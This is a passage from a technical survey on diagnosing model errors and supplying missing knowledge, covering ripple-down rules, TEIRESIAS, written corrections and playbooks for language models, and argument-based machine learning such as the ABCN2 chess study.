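In the survey, developers examined errors by a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. Nguyen and colleagues identified eight hypotheses in their answers:

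- Three concerned the supply of examples: a small dataset, too little variety, or an imbalance between classes.
- Two concerned classes with similar or overlapping features, which may mean that an attribute is missing.
- The other three were wrong labels, a spurious correlation and incomplete training.

None of the developers hypothesized that a rule or fact was missing, perhaps because both tasks were ordinary classification. They also proposed 13 actions, including correcting labels, collecting specific new examples, generating variations of existing ones, giving some examples more weight, creating new features and changing the model. The actions they chose usually followed from their hypotheses. For example, those who suspected too little variety in the data often wanted to collect or generate more.

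Nguyen and colleagues also counted what developers wanted an attribution tool to show. Information about missing data came up 26 times, the effect of changing labels 14 times, and the effect of removing a group of examples 11 times. Nobody chose the effect of removing a single example, which most attribution research has focused on. The survey was small and used a mock-up, so the counts reflect what developers tend to suspect rather than which gaps are most common. If people choose a repair based on their first guess, they need a way to find out when that guess is wrong.

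### Why a successful repair can mislead

Suppose a language model gives the wrong answer to "It is 11 p.m. in London in January. What time is it in Tokyo?" It may not have learned that Tokyo is nine hours ahead, or it may make mistakes when adding hours past midnight. Training it on 500 worked examples could fix either problem, so an improvement would not show which problem the model had. The developer could learn more by asking the original question with the nine-hour difference stated, and separately asking what time it is nine hours after 11 p.m. If the model answers both correctly, the missing fact is the more likely cause.

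Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, notes that reducing errors by changing one stage of a system does not prove that the stage was the only root cause, because the stages interact and a change to an early one affects everything after it. For a model that miscounts the letters in a word, Boman proposes comparing the effects of supplying a correct letter-by-letter breakdown, a slightly corrupted one, and irrelevant text of the same length. If only the correct breakdown helps, the improvement comes from its content and not from the extra text. Boman does not report results for these comparisons.

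Sometimes a repair raises a model's score even though the model wasn't missing the ability being tested. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3.5-9B on reading questions, using a benchmark that accepted only exact matches. The model had been answering in full sentences, and an 18-word instruction to answer with the shortest suitable phrase from the text raised its score by 66.2 points. When the researchers instead counted any response that contained the correct answer, the model scored 96.1% without the instruction.

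Jin and colleagues also tested diagnoses on a large scale, with language models that used tools to carry out tasks. They labeled the cause of each failure before looking at any repair results, so they could not fit the diagnosis to whatever worked. Then they compared the repair that matched the diagnosis with repairs meant for other causes.

| Diagnosed failure | Matching repair | Advantage over the average of the other repairs |
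|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a failed tool call | Software that reports errors and allows another try | 9.6 points |
| Lack of knowledge or reasoning ability | A stronger model | 64.5 points |
| Not following the right procedure | Written instructions for the task | 3.8 points (not statistically significant) |

The result for execution failures supports the diagnosis, because the matching repair also did better than any other repair that kept the same model. Switching to a stronger model gave a much larger gain, but this is weak evidence of what the original model lacked, because a stronger model fixed more failures of every kind than any other repair.

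A failed repair does not disprove a diagnosis either. In 59.7% of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, no single repair worked. Some of those cases may have had two faults, like the loan student whose answer stayed wrong after one bad rule was deleted. Testing repairs together as well as separately can reveal such cases, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of repairs.

Chance is another possible explanation. One of Nguyen and colleagues' interviewees noted that training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, which makes it hard to know whether a bug is fixed. When Caruana and colleagues' model showed a sudden rise in pneumonia risk at age 86, they suggested retraining it on other samples of patients to see whether the rise persisted. If it did, overfitting would be less likely, but the rise could still come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently,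 or from age being a proxy for something nobody had measured.

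## Supplying the missing rule directly

If a model lacks a rule, an expert can write one and add it without collecting examples or retraining anything. The hard part is deciding what the rule should say, which Davis (1979) argues in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* is much easier with a particular error to explain. Asking a doctor what a program should know about patients gives the doctor little guidance. It helps to show the doctor a case the program got wrong, along with the facts and rules it used, and ask what the doctor knows that would have prevented the mistake.

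### A missing rule in MYCIN

Davis built TEIRESIAS to put that second question to experts using MYCIN, a program that identified the likely causes of an infection and recommended antibiotics. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but an expert can trace and repair them in the same way as learned rules. Each rule has a strength, where 1 means certainty.

In the demonstration, MYCIN concluded that a patient was probably infected with *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that pseudomonas was wrong and that a klebsiella and a proteus were missing. TEIRESIAS began with the incorrect answer and led the expert back through the reasoning.

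1. The pseudomonas conclusion came from Rule 184. This rule finds weak evidence (0.3) for pseudomonas if the organism's category is unknown and it is a rod-shaped, gram-negative bacterium that can live with or without oxygen.
2. The expert said that the rule was correct but should not have fired, because MYCIN should have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have concluded this category. One had failed because it requires an unknown gram stain (a standard laboratory test), and the other because it requires an infection caught in a hospital. The expert said that both were right to fail.
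4. The only remaining explanation was a missing rule.

The expert then typed in Rule 383. Under this rule, if the infection is primary bacteremia, a type of bloodstream infection, and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS keeps a statistical summary of the existing rules on each topic. The summary showed that rules about category that mention the infection and the site also tend to mention the portal of entry, the route the bacteria took into the body. TEIRESIAS displayed this pattern and suggested adding a condition on the portal of entry. It took the value, the gastrointestinal tract, from the patient's record, and the expert accepted the condition.

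When TEIRESIAS reran the case, all three errors were gone. The category was now known, so Rule 184 no longer fired, and another rule that needed the category fired and concluded that klebsiella and proteus were likely. Adding a rule could remove an incorrect answer here only because Rule 184 contains a negative condition, "the category is not known".

The session demonstrates a procedure but does not measure how well it works. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and chose one that would show off many of the tool's features. That deletion caused all three errors, which is why one new rule corrected them. The log lists the tool's designer as the author of Rule 383, so the "expert" apparently knew the answer in advance.

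Copying the portal of entry from the current patient ensures that the rule will work for that patient, but Davis notes that the right condition may be broader. Relying on the summary also assumes that the existing rules are a good guide to new ones, which may not be true. TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had gone wrong. Davis only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the others, and described this as a difficult problem.

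### Exceptions and cornerstone cases

*Ripple-down rules*, a method that Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Australia, limits these side effects. The expert leaves the faulty rule as it is and attaches an exception that applies only when that rule fires. The system also stores the case that prompted each correction as a *cornerstone case*. If a new rule would change the answer for a stored case, the expert has to either add conditions that distinguish the new case from the stored one or agree that the new conclusion is right for both.

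*An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Preston, Compton and colleagues, demonstrates this with advice about what to wear. One rule recommends a raincoat if the rain is heavy. On a hot day with little wind, the expert would rather wear shorts and carry an umbrella. To see how the check works, suppose the system has stored two earlier days, which are not from the paper.

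| Day | Rain | Temperature | Wind | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored day 1 | high | cold | high | raincoat |
| Stored day 2 | high | hot | high | raincoat |
| New day | high | hot | low | shorts and umbrella |

The expert starts with the exception "no raincoat if it is hot". This leaves day 1 alone but would take away the raincoat on day 2, so the system displays day 2 and requires another condition. The expert compares the two days, realizes that an umbrella is useless in a high wind, and adds "and the wind is low". The raincoat rule now reads:

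- Wear a raincoat if the rain is high,
  - unless it is hot and the wind is low.

The expert adds separate rules for the shorts and the umbrella, and each goes through the same check. Preston and colleagues report that even with thousands of stored cases, experts usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of them.

The check covers only stored cases, so it can miss a bad rule. In the demonstration, the expert chooses low wind as the only condition for recommending an umbrella. Unless that rule is attached to the raincoat rule, it will recommend an umbrella on calm, dry days, and the system will accept the rule if no such day is stored.

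Exceptions also let experts use rough definitions. In a medical example from Preston and colleagues, a level of the hormone TSH above 6 counts as high. A level of 6.5 may not justify the usual conclusion when the patient's other results are also borderline. The expert can add an exception for levels between 6 and 8 in that situation, without redefining "high" for every other rule.

Cornerstone cases can also reveal a missing attribute. If the sparrow is the cornerstone case for "flies if it has wings", an expert who tries to make an exception for the penguin will find no recorded attribute that separates it from the sparrow. The expert then has to think of a new attribute to record. Asking experts to argue for their answers often has the same result.

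Someone still has to notice that an answer is wrong. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues describe a program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because it has no rule that only women can be. They propose a warning whenever a case has a value that did not appear in earlier cases that followed the same rules. When they rebuilt a medical system of 600 rules by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered a warning unnecessarily. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings missed some errors. The system checks each attribute separately, so it does not detect a new combination of familiar values.

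### Sixteen thousand rules in a pathology laboratory

The best evidence that experts can keep supplying missing rules comes from pathology laboratories, which add comments to test results to help doctors interpret them. In the early 1990s, specialists built a ripple-down system called PEIRS to write these comments. They wrote the rules themselves, without a programmer, while their laboratory was using the system, and commercial versions followed.

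*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes 29 months of use at one laboratory. Experts added over 16,000 rules while the system interpreted about six million cases. Writing the rules took 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule and 12 hours per month. Staff edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports. Quinlan estimated that interviews with specialists produce a few rules per working day, although a small exception to an existing rule is easier to write than a rule from scratch.

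The authors had a financial interest in the software, so these results call for some caution. Although the average edit rate was low, it varied between the laboratory's knowledge bases, which are separate rule sets for different kinds of test. One had over 9,000 rules, and staff still edited about 5% of its reports. Its subject may have been harder, but having many rules clearly does not guarantee accuracy. The edit rate also counts only the comments that staff chose to change, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

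The laboratory data also don't include a comparison with a program that learns rules from the same cases. Preston and colleagues cite simulations in which correcting errors one at a time produced rules at least as compact and accurate as learned ones. But the "experts" in such simulations are programs, and Compton and colleagues based theirs on rules that a learner had already induced. The simulations show that the order of corrections does little harm, but they don't show that human experts know more than a learner could find in the data.

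### Written corrections for language models

A language model has no rule that an expert could attach an exception to, but it can follow written instructions. Developers can therefore store a correction as text and add it to the model's input when a similar case comes up, without changing the model's weights.

Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, tried an early version of this with a model that wrote step-by-step plans. One plan for seeing an alligator allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car. A user responded with general advice, "Get in a car before driving", which the system stored. When a similar plan appeared later, the system retrieved the advice, and a second model used it to propose an edit.

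The researchers tested this on 72 reworded versions of earlier plans. With retrieved advice, the second model proposed exactly the right edit 16.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a model trained without advice. The difference is only seven plans, although many correct edits were also counted as wrong because their wording didn't match exactly. In a separate test, Tandon and colleagues supplied advice from other, similar-looking plans, and the success rate fell to 3%.

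Current language models can apply the advice without a second model, and can often write it themselves. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, in which copies of one model take three roles. One attempts a task, another reviews what went right or wrong, and a third turns the lessons into short entries in a "playbook" that the model reads before later tasks. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the model.

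ACE's playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks using simulated email and other apps. Filling the prompt with as many training examples as would fit raised the score to only 46.0%, so the lessons drawn from the examples helped much more than the examples themselves.

The separate review step contributed little of this gain. With one pass through the training tasks, ACE scored 56.8% with the review and 55.1% without it. The version without the review still wrote lessons from the model's attempts, so the 1.7-point difference measures only what a more careful diagnosis adds.

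The reviews also depend on good evidence. On AppWorld, the model can see whether its code ran, and ACE still reached 57.2% without the correct answers. The model had no such signal when labeling terms in financial documents, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook during that test without correct answers.

Experts can also write the instructions in advance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of language models and supporting software on 87 tasks, with and without folders of expert guidance called *skills*. The guidance raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of these combinations, the models also wrote their own guidance before starting, and they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no guidance. Some of what they wrote was wrong but stated confidently. Unlike ACE's model, these models had no failed attempt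 to learn from, which may partly explain the different results.

### Written rules compared with retraining

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares written rules with retraining. The system helps language models use software tools, such as a program that looks up family relationships. In one failure, a model used such a program to look up the maternal grandfather of a medieval ruler of Kiev, and the program found no data. RIMRULE had a language model compare the failed attempt with a correct one and write a rule that if a question involves a complex family relationship, the model should find the intermediate relatives one at a time. The system keeps a rule only if it improves the model's performance on the question that prompted it.

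Many of the resulting rules overlap, so RIMRULE prunes them by minimizing a cost:

cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of original failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the penalty for length. Suppose the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, but only 70 without one particular rule. Removing that rule raises the second part of the cost from 50.0 to 61.1, so it stays unless its length adds more than 11.1 to the cost. Oddly, if the rules correct fewer than 50 of the 100 failures, correcting even fewer lowers the cost. Gao and colleagues say this does not matter in practice, because pruning starts from rules that already correct many failures.

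Pruning reduced one set of rules from 151 to 121 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.6%. Asking a language model to merge the rules instead lowered accuracy to 52.1%.

The table compares four versions of Llama 3.2, a small language model, on two benchmarks of tool use.

| Test | Original | With rules | Retrained | Retrained, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random questions | 26.5% | 31.1% | 43.8% | 50.0% |
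| ToolHop, new tools | 35.1% | 43.1% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| BFCL, random questions | 50.1% | 56.6% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| BFCL, new tools | 45.0% | 48.5% | 58.7% | 62.7% |

Retraining worked better than rules in three of the four tests. The exception was ToolHop with new tools, where rules did better by about two questions out of only 51. But adding rules to the retrained model improved its score in every test, by 3.6 to 6.6 points, so the rules supplied something that retraining missed.

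Gao and colleagues also tested whether the rules helped more than raw examples. The original model scored 1.2 to 5.2 points lower when given similar training examples instead of the rules. The rules' advantage over the data they came from was smaller than in the ACE experiment.

Written corrections can take effect immediately, which is one practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), researchers wrote 200 facts into a model's external memory. The model could use them immediately, and its answers to 200 other questions hardly changed. The researchers tested the new facts with the same questions they had used to store them, so the results don't show whether the model could answer rephrased questions.

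It is also easy to delete a correction that turns out to be wrong or out of date, whereas retraining spreads its effects across many of the model's weights. Rules derived from one model can also help another. Rules that Gao and colleagues derived from Llama 3.2's failures raised the ToolHop score of o1-mini, a stronger model, from 53.2% to 57.4%, though they did not help GPT-4o on that benchmark.

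However, a model has to read the corrections every time it uses them, which adds expense. Providers can reduce this expense by storing the processed text. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 91.8% of the input was already stored, which cut input costs by 82.6%. They also report that building a playbook for AppWorld took about two and a half hours, compared with 15 hours for another way of improving prompts, but they did not time retraining.

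### Corrections that conflict or spread too far

A correction can do harm if it applies too widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a table to answer questions about cancer trials. Some answers are not in the table and need a rule, such as one that works out a drug's type from its name. When the system receives corrected answers, a language model writes a short program that reproduces them, which the system stores for later questions.

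Corrections to 299 questions produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the system's F1 score for these worked-out answers rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. When the researchers drew corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs had not simply memorized the corrections. But the corrections came from an answer key, so the experiment did not measure how long experts would need to write them.

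Scores rose by more than one point on ten of the 31 kinds of question and hardly changed on 20. On the last kind, 17 questions about drugs that block blood vessel growth, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a program written for a similar kind of question. The 299 corrected questions included some of this kind, so rerunning those before accepting the program, as ripple-down rules do with cornerstone cases, would probably have exposed the problem. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should have to approve every learned rule.

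Other systems try to prevent this by storing the conditions under which a correction applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18 that wrongly leaves out those who are exactly 18. Replacing "more than 18" with "18 or more" corrects this query but would ruin one for people older than 18. The system therefore stores the correction with the condition that the boundary value must be included, and a separate program decides whether to use it. Similarly, in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a language model repairs written rules that are too broad by adding exceptions and keeping the old ones, much as an expert does with ripple-down rules.

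A new correction may also contradict information that the model already has. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process documents in advance and reuse the result. Unless the systems rebuilt the stored result, they repeated outdated facts on most test items, even when given the corrections. Corrections worked much better when they named the question they answered, but the systems then accepted false corrections almost as often as true ones.

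Rewriting all the entries together to resolve conflicts can erase useful information. Zhang and colleagues observed a system that had a language model rewrite its notes after every task. In one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. ACE avoids this by adding and changing entries individually.

### Finding the right correction

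A language model may never receive the correction it needs, or may receive it and not use it, whereas a conventional rule system applies a rule whenever its conditions are met. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of about 34,000 skills. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Guidance available to the model | Success rate |
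|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, with the model free to choose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| The whole collection, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| The whole collection, without the right skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Guidance raised the model's score by 20 points when the model was required to read it, but by less than five when it had to find the guidance itself. Part of the problem was the search, since the best method placed only 65.5% of the right skills among its top five results. But even when the right skills were the only ones available, the model loaded all of them in only 49% of its attempts.

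Li and colleagues found that failing to open the guidance was usually not the main obstacle. Their tests included newer models and supplied the right skills with each task, so the models didn't have to search a large collection. Together, the two results suggest that retrieval becomes a serious problem mainly as the collection grows.

Irrelevant guidance can also be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues removed the right skills from the collection, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no guidance. A growing store of corrections therefore needs regular pruning, and the model needs a way to reject all of them when none applies.

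## Having an expert explain single cases

An expert who can't write a good general rule may still be able to say why one particular case has its label. In *argument-based machine learning*, the expert gives only this reason, called an *argument*, and a program works out the rest of the rule from the training examples. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* (Možina, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who cites fever as the reason for diagnosing a patient with pneumonia. The program has to use this reason for that patient but can ignore it for others, since fever may be typical of only some kinds of pneumonia.

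With ripple-down rules, the expert's conditions become the rule unchanged. Here, the program can add conditions and choose thresholds, so the expert has less to get right.

### How a reason constrains the rules

Možina (2009), in *Argument Based Machine Learning*, describes ABCN2, a program that adds arguments to an older rule learner called CN2. In CN2, a rule covers an example if all the rule's conditions are true of it. ABCN2 applies a stricter test to any example that has arguments. A rule covers such an example only if:

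1. all the rule's conditions are true of the example,
2. the conditions include every reason in at least one argument for the label, and
3. the conditions do not include all the reasons in any argument against the label.

In the example, an imaginary applicant named Miss White received credit. She has a regular job and blond hair, and she is not rich. An expert says that she received credit *because* she has a regular job and *despite* not being rich. The four possible rules in the table are all true of Miss White and make no errors on the small training set, so CN2 would accept any of them.

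| Approve credit if the applicant is | Includes the reason for | Includes the reason against | Covers Miss White in ABCN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond | no | no | no |
| blond and not rich | no | yes | no |
| employed and not rich | yes | yes | no |
| employed and blond | yes | no | yes |

The only rule that passes still includes hair color, because the expert said nothing about it. Adding the argument "despite being blond" would exclude that rule too. ABCN2 therefore ensures that the rule includes a good reason, but it removes a bad reason only if the expert names it.

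CN2 builds a rule by starting with no conditions and adding them one at a time. When an example comes with an expert's argument, ABCN2 starts with the expert's reason instead. In one of Možina's experiments, a program learned to classify animals, and its rules for reptiles covered snakes and turtles but missed four-legged reptiles with teeth. The program presented a tortoise for explanation, and the reason given for calling it a reptile was that it has a backbone and lays eggs. Birds and most fish also meet those two conditions, so ABCN2 kept them and added "not aquatic" and "no feathers". The new rule covers the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile that the old rules got wrong. It would still miss a crocodile if the data recorded crocodiles as aquatic.

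Starting from an expert's argument makes it harder to compare rules fairly. A program that tries many rules will probably find some that look good by luck. Suppose 1,000 worthless rules each cover five examples, and each example has an even chance of having the predicted label. About 31 of these rules will look perfect, but among only ten such rules, probably none will. In Možina's test on 300 artificial data sets, the best rule always looked 100% accurate, while its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. ABCN2 tries fewer rules when it starts from an argument, so the resulting rule can look worse than an equally good one from a wider search. To correct for this, ABCN2 lowers its estimate of a rule's accuracy according to how many rules it tried.

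### The questions for the expert

Možina sets out the conversation in seven steps. A knowledge engineer, who understands the learning program, usually conducts it.

1. Select a *critical example*, a training example that the current model gets wrong.
2. Show it to the expert along with the model's explanation, and ask why it has its label.
3. Get at least one reason that the model's explanation did not already contain.
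4. Express the reason in terms of recorded attributes, and create a new attribute if none fits.
5. Retrain the model and look for a *counterexample*, a training example that fits the expert's reason but has a different label.
6. Ask the expert why the two examples have different labels, add the answer to the reason, and return to step 5 until no counterexample remains.
7. Remove any reasons that turn out to be unnecessary.

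The engineer then selects another critical example, and stops when there are none left or the model is good enough.

Many examples with the other label may happen to fit the expert's reason, but most do no harm. The program therefore shows the expert a counterexample only if the new model's explanation of it includes the expert's reason and the model predicts its label less well than before.

The last step is necessary because people who want to be convincing tend to give more reasons than they need, and a rule with too many conditions covers too few cases. The engineer can drop a reason if the rule still gets the critical example right, no new counterexample appears, and the shorter argument also fits similar examples. To check the last condition, the expert looks at one similar example and decides whether the argument applies. As of 2018, Možina's group had not used this step, although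 experts gave overly specific arguments in almost every project. In one project, an expert explaining why a student's program was correct often listed many features of the code, many of which proved redundant.

### Which error to ask about

Experts have time to explain only a few cases, so it matters which ones are chosen. ABCN2 originally selected the example with the largest error. It divided the training examples into ten parts, predicted each part using a model trained on the other nine, and repeated this four times with different divisions. The critical example was the one whose correct label received the lowest average probability.

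The example with the largest error may be an outlier that the expert can't explain or that resembles no other example. Suppose a model gives one unusual patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 3%, and gives the correct diagnoses of 12 patients who resemble one another about 30% each. Asking the expert about the unusual patient may fix only one case, while asking about a typical member of the group could fix 12. Možina reports that later experiments favored typical errors. One way to find them is to group the misclassified examples by similarity and select the example at the center of a group.

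The labels are already known, unlike in active learning, so the program can find cases where the model is confident but wrong, such as the white dog it classifies as a cat. This works only if the training set includes such a case.

Neither way of selecting errors finds examples that the model gets right for a bad reason. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was mostly right about the patients in the records, so few of those patients would have become critical examples. As of 2018, Možina had not found a good way to select cases like these.

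### The bad bishop

In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008) used the method to teach a program the chess concept of a "bad" bishop. A bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one color for the whole game. Players call it bad when its own side's pawns stand on that color and get in its way. They agree on the general idea but find it hard to define.

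Two of the paper's authors, both titled chess players, served as the experts. In 200 positions from real games, they judged 78 black bishops to be bad. The researchers used 100 positions for training and 100 for testing. The attributes were about 100 measurements that the chess program Crafty uses to evaluate a position.

Before the experts explained anything, ABCN2 learned four rules that classified 72% of the test positions correctly. This is not very impressive, since always answering "not bad" would have scored about 61%.

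The first critical example was a good bishop that the rules had misclassified. The experts said the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement, so it was not bad. Crafty's mobility attribute counts the squares a bishop attacks, and any piece in the way lowers the count. Here the piece in the way was a knight that could easily move. The attribute was faulty for this purpose, so the researchers programmed a new one that counts only pawns as obstacles. They then attached the reason "the new mobility is high" to the position.

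After retraining, ABCN2 found a counterexample, a bishop with high mobility on the new measure that the experts had judged to be bad. When they compared the two positions, the experts noticed that the bad bishop had more pawns on its color and that some of them occupied the center. No attribute in use captured this. The researchers added a score for such pawns, with weights that the experts helped to choose, and extended the reason to "the new mobility is high and the pawn score is low". ABCN2 found no more counterexamples and chose the thresholds itself:

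- A bishop is not bad if its mobility is at least 4 and its pawn score is at most 32.

This rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions, and all 39 bishops were good.

Another critical example led to an attribute for whether the opponent was blocking those pawns. The counterexample was the same mobile but bad bishop as before, and the experts again added the pawn score to their reason. ABCN2 added a minimum mobility requirement without help. The finished rule covered 19 good bishops and no bad ones.

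A third critical example was a bad bishop. The experts said that its own pawns blocked both of its diagonals, and this became another attribute. The first counterexample was a good bishop that, together with the queen, threatened the opponent's king. Describing that threat would have taken several very complicated attributes, so the researchers left it out and ABCN2 produced a different counterexample, a good bishop that could still move fairly freely among the pawns. The final rule classifies a bishop as bad if its blocked-diagonal score is at least 20 and its mobility is at most 3. It covered 18 bad bishops and no good ones.

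Over eight rounds, the experts supplied seven arguments and the researchers added five attributes. Accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95%.

The experts had also tried to write rules for bad bishops by hand. Možina reports that these rules scored 56%, worse than always answering "not bad". The experts found this slow and difficult because they had to consider at once everything that might matter. They preferred explaining single positions, although the study does not report how long either approach took.

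### Separating the attributes from the arguments

To check whether the new attributes alone explained the improvement, Možina and colleagues gave them, without the arguments, to classic CN2, logistic regression and the decision-tree program C4.5. All three methods improved as the attributes were added, which shows that the attributes were useful on their own. ABCN2 outperformed all three, and the researchers conclude that the arguments also helped.

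The evidence that the arguments helped is weaker than the evidence that the attributes did. With 100 test positions, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 80% for ABCN2's initial accuracy and about 89% to 98% for its final accuracy, so the overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance. But a method that scored 90% would have been only five positions behind ABCN2, and the paper shows the other methods' scores only on a graph. ABCN2 also differs from classic CN2 in how it evaluates and combines rules, so part of its lead may not come from the arguments.

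The study covers one concept, and the people who explained the training positions had also labeled the test positions. A score of 95% means that the rules agree well with these two players, but others might judge some bishops differently. The researchers did not have the experts explain randomly chosen positions, so we don't know how much the selection of critical examples contributed. More labeled positions might also have helped, but they could not have fixed the mobility attribute, which would still have treated a knight like a pawn.

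Another experiment from Možina's 2009 work separates the two contributions more clearly. The task was to classify companies' credit status from 18 attributes, with 2,500 companies for training and 2,500 for testing.

| What the program received | Number of rules | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original attributes | 40 | 95% |
| One argument, and the new attribute it required | 27 | 97% |
| A second argument, with no new attribute | 6 | 99.9% |

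The second argument was that a company had good credit because it had paid no debts late. The program already had this attribute but had not used it well. CN2 adds one condition at a time and keeps those that immediately improve the rule, so it passed over this one, which helped only in combination with another. The argument made ABCN2 start from this condition. However, the researchers took both arguments from the rules that experts had used to define credit status, so the experiment shows the effect of perfect reasons.

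In a similar experiment on credit applications, answers about five critical examples were enough for six of ABCN2's seven rules to match the experts' existing rules exactly. Rules learned with and without arguments did about equally well on the training examples, but on the test examples those learned with arguments scored 89% and those learned without them scored 76%. The rules learned without arguments had relied on patterns that held only in the training data.

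Experts will sometimes give bad reasons. Možina tested this by attaching random arguments to up to 20 examples in each of 25 data sets, and found no significant change in accuracy. He concludes that experts' arguments are unlikely to do harm, because they should be better than random ones. But random mistakes vary, whereas experts who share a false belief may give the same bad reason for case after case, and the test does not show how that would affect accuracy.

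### Diagnosing tremor

In *Elicitation of neurological knowledge with argument-based machine learning*, Groznik, Guid and colleagues (2013) used data from 122 patients to develop a system that distinguishes essential tremor, Parkinsonian tremor and a mixture of the two. The system was meant to give neurologists a second opinion and reduce the number of patients who need an expensive brain scan.

Možina describes three critical examples from this project, each of which revealed a different gap.

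- **A missing attribute.** Asked why a patient had essential tremor, the neurologist pointed to "harmonics", a pattern in the patient's drawings. No attribute recorded it, but the engineers could calculate it from four that were already in the data.
- **A wrong label.** While trying to explain another patient's diagnosis, the neurologist realized that someone had overlooked strong symptoms, and changed the diagnosis.
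- **A wrong value.** The neurologist could not explain a third case because one of the recorded assessments was incorrect. Once the engineers had corrected it, the model no longer had trouble with this patient.

All three began as an error by the model, and the same question led to three different repairs. Adding more patients would not have corrected the two mistakes in the records. But the method checks only cases that the model gets wrong, so it misses wrong labels that match the model's predictions. Correcting only the labels that differ from the predictions can also make the model look more accurate than it is, if the corrected cases count toward its score.

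The final model had an accuracy of 91%, and neurologists judged all 13 of its rules suitable for explaining a diagnosis. *ABML Knowledge Refinement Loop* (Guid and colleagues, 2012) also measured the model during its development and found that it became increasingly consistent with the neurologist's knowledge. This consistency is expected, since the rules have to contain the neurologist's own reasons, so it is not independent evidence that those reasons are right.

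### Turning advice about one case into background knowledge

ABCN2's rules use a fixed list of attributes for each example. Inductive logic programming can also learn rules about how things are related, but it needs suitable background knowledge, which a specialist usually has to write. In *Automating the ILP Setup Task*, Walker, O'Reilly and colleagues (2010) generate this knowledge from advice about single examples.

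They illustrate this with a program that learns when an airplane is ready to fly. A teacher says that plane 1 is ready because it has fuel, that plane 1 is ready because its landing gear is down, and that plane 2 is not ready because it is damaged. The system then works as follows:

1. It replaces the names of particular planes with a variable, so that "plane 1 has fuel" becomes "X has fuel".
2. It reverses advice about negative examples, so that "plane 2 is damaged" becomes "X is not damaged".
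3. It combines the pieces in several ways, such as "X has fuel, and X's gear is down, and X is not damaged".
4. It adds each combination to the background knowledge as a new concept that rules can use.

The system has to try several combinations of advice because advice can be ambiguous. If a teacher says that Alice got to work by taking the bus and Bob got to work by walking, the two reasons are alternatives, and a rule that required both would be wrong. The search starts with combinations that use all the advice, then tries the advice about one example at a time, then single pieces. If none of these gives an acceptable rule, it tries conditions the teacher never mentioned.

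ABCN2 is stricter than Walker and colleagues' system, which can use part of an expert's advice or abandon it altogether. In ABCN2, an expert's reason may be incomplete, but all of it has to appear in at least one rule, even if it is wrong.

The system was tested on 14 tasks about drones and armored vehicles, with lessons written by outside experts. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 57% on average.

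| Training examples per task | Advice | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 74.0% |
| 4 | yes | 93.8% |
| 10 | yes | 100% |

This experiment directly compares explanations with more data, and explanations helped far more. But the advice was careful and detailed. In the airplane example, the teacher's three remarks contain every condition in the correct definition, so the program only has to work out how to combine them. To simulate less careful teachers, Walker and colleagues randomly removed conditions from the end of each piece of advice. Even when each removal had a 50% chance, accuracy with only a few examples stayed above 80%, still better than with 100 examples and no advice. They did not test false advice.

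### Correcting the explanation of a right answer

A doctor who reads a model's explanations can find a bad reason even when the answer is right. *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) extends the rule learner Aleph so that medical experts can correct both its answers and its explanations. The corrections become constraints on the rules Aleph learns next.

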